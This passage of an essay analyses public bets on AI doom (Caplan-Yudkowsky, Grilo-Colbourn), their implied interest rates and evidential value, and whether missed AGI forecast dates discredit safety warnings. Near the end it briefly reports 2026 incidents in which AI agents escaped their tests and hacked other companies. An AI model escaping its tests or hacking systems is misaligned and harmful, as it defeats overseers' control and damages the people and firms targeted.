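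The usual solution is for the optimist to pay first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that AI is likely to kill everyone. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), the world hasn't ended if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth.

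Grilo made a larger bet of this kind with Greg Colbourn in 2024. Colbourn had said that AGI was up to five years away and would bring doom with a probability of about 90%. Grilo put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any heir is alive at the end of 2027, they must transfer €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028 (Grilo, 2024, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*). According to *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026), Colbourn later accepted Caplan's terms too, taking $250 and agreeing to pay $500 if he loses.

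Each bet doubles the optimist's money after inflation if humanity survives, so the implied real interest rate depends only on the number of years *T*:

real interest rate = 2^(1/*T*) − 1

Grilo was due to get back twice his money after 3.67 years, a return of about 20.8% a year. His alternative was to leave the money in shares, which he expected to earn 5% a year after inflation and so grow by a factor of 1.05^3.67, or about 1.20. To match that, he needed a 1.20 / 2 = 60% chance of payment. He expected about 90%, and nearly all the doubt was about whether Colbourn would pay.

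By the same calculation, and assuming he could also earn 5%, Colbourn would gain on average if the chance of extinction by the deadline was above 40%.

| Bet | Years | Real interest | Break-even chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky | 13 | 5.5% | 6% |
| Grilo–Colbourn | 3.67 | 20.8% | 40% |
| Caplan–Colbourn | Just under 4 | At least 19% | About 40% |

A prepaid bet is very close to a loan, so these bets are weak evidence that Yudkowsky thinks doom by 2030 is more than 6% likely or that Colbourn thinks doom by 2027 is more than 40% likely. The economist Scott Sumner made the comparison to a loan under Caplan's post by asking whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. Colbourn did say, however, that there was about a 50% chance that he would never have to pay.

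Extinction would cancel a bank loan as well as a bet, so a pessimist should take whichever is cheaper, however likely doom is. A commenter told Colbourn to borrow the €10,000 instead and repay about €15,000. Colbourn replied that he couldn't get a bank loan without a stable income, and that the interest rate on a loan secured on cryptocurrency was about 10% a year and might rise above 15%. Even at 15%, he would have owed about €16,700, less than the €20,000 plus inflation that he owes Grilo.

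Colbourn took the worse deal mainly to show that he meant what he said. He also thought that getting money to PauseAI right away was worth far more than getting it twice as much in 2028. Some commenters complained that betting for publicity makes bets less useful as evidence of what anyone believes, which is true of this one. Yudkowsky's bet is even weaker evidence. He had lost two large bets in 2016 and joked that he wanted to use Caplan's winning streak to save the world, and he said the bet didn't necessarily represent a strong view.

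Prepayment also makes it hard to guarantee that the pessimist will pay. If Colbourn set aside €20,000 as security, he would have less money to use before the world ended than if he had never bet. Without security, Grilo has to trust Colbourn, who expected the world to end, to pay him. Colbourn says he would honor the debt. He also says somebody told him that a contract secured on a house probably wouldn't be enforceable.

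Caplan thinks "doomers", a nickname for people who expect AI to kill everyone, would borrow heavily if they took their own view seriously. His argument holds only for people who are very confident of doom soon. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance over four years should accept only about three percentage points of extra interest a year, compared with more than 25 for someone who gives it a 60% chance. Borrowing also makes sense only for people who want to spend the money quickly, and anyone with savings can do that without a loan.

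### How much should a win or loss change anyone's mind?

Suppose one view of AI gave Brundage a 91% chance of winning and another gave him 5%. To find how strongly a result favors one view over the other, divide the probabilities that they gave to that result:

if Brundage loses: 0.95 / 0.09 ≈ 10.5 to 1 for the skeptical view

if Brundage wins: 0.91 / 0.05 ≈ 18 to 1 for the short-timeline view

The first ratio uses the exact break-even of 20/22. Someone who began equally confident in the two views should end up about 91% confident in the skeptical view if Brundage loses, or 95% confident in his view if he wins. A win would shift confidence more because it would surprise the skeptic more than a loss would surprise Brundage.

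These ratios hold only if the panel correctly judges whether AI could do eight tasks. The evidence weakens quickly as the panel's chance of error rises. In the next table, the 91% and 5% are the chances that AI can really do eight tasks, and the panel is equally likely to err in either direction.

| Chance of a wrong verdict | A loss favors the skeptical view by | A win favors the short-timeline view by |
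|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.5 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| 10% | 5.0 to 1 | 5.9 to 1 |
| 20% | 3.0 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |

A 10% chance of a wrong verdict seems too low if the count is close, because phrases like "Pulitzer-caliber" are open to interpretation. If AI has clearly done only three tasks, the chance is near zero.

Which tasks AI fails also affects how strongly a loss for Brundage favors the skeptical view. Suppose AI does none of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks but all seven others, so Brundage loses by one task. If this outcome had a 6% chance on the short-timeline view, out of 9% for any loss, and a 20% chance on the skeptical view, out of 95%, it would favor the skeptical view by only 20 / 6, or about 3.3 to 1. Any worse result would favor it by 75 / 3, or 25 to 1.

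These splits are invented, and a different one could reverse the conclusion. A skeptic who expected AI to manage three or four tasks might have put only 5 points on a score of seven. That score would then slightly favor the short-timeline view, at 6 to 5, even though Brundage would have lost. For people who want to learn from the bet, the score is therefore more useful than the winner.

The bet also can't provide much evidence on whether moderate forecasters or confident skeptics are right. If Brundage loses, the result would favor the 5% forecast over Metaculus's 17% by only 0.95 / 0.83, or 1.14 to 1.

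### Do missed dates discredit the warnings?

Some of the people who have publicly predicted AGI by a certain date are also trying to persuade governments that AI could be catastrophic. If those dates pass without AGI, the public may dismiss their warnings as well as their forecasts.

Marcus argues that this damage has already begun. He wants more work on AI safety and thinks that even 10 or 20 years isn't long, but he worries about a "boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive". He also complains that forecasts of imminent AGI enriched the AI companies through free publicity and convinced the US government that it had to have the technology. This second complaint doesn't depend on the dates being wrong, since a forecast of AGI in two years attracts investors whether or not it comes true.

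The White House advisers David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan have already used the argument. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces interviews with researchers worried about AI, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, quotes them as saying that events had proved the doomers wrong. They said this before most of the deadlines in the calendar had arrived, so a forecaster can evidently lose credibility before a date passes if progress looks disappointing.

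A stock market crash could have the same effect. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* suggests that if the AI boom collapsed, the idea that AGI is imminent might lose credibility, and so might effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. It also says it is too early to tell. A crash would be poor evidence about AGI, since companies can overspend on a technology that works, but many people would treat it as conclusive.

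The best counterargument is that a warning can be justified even when the disaster is unlikely. If experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe within three years, they should say so, even though nine times out of ten it won't happen. Calling that crying wolf would be unfair, but people who heard the date and missed the 10% will see it that way. Forecasters could avoid some of this damage by always giving the probability with the date.

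Events may also affect public concern about AI more than forecast dates do. In September 2026, before any forecast had come due, The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* argued that the summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped their tests and hacked other companies, had discredited the people who dismissed AI risk. If AI keeps causing incidents like these, the public is unlikely to relax just because AGI is a year late. But people could relax if AI becomes very useful and causes little visible harm for several years, since both the missed date and their own experience would give them reason not to worry.

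Neither side of this argument has much evidence beyond single episodes. A survey that asked the same people about AI risk before and after a well-known predicted date passed would be much better evidence, and the end of 2027 is an obvious opportunity to run one.

The latest warnings are especially vulnerable because outsiders can't check much of the evidence for them. METR's November report on Anthropic did more than anything else to bring forecasts back to 2027, but Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, which it considers proprietary. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and has given some of the most alarming forecasts, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Until then, most people can judge the forecasters only by whether their predictions for 2027 come true.
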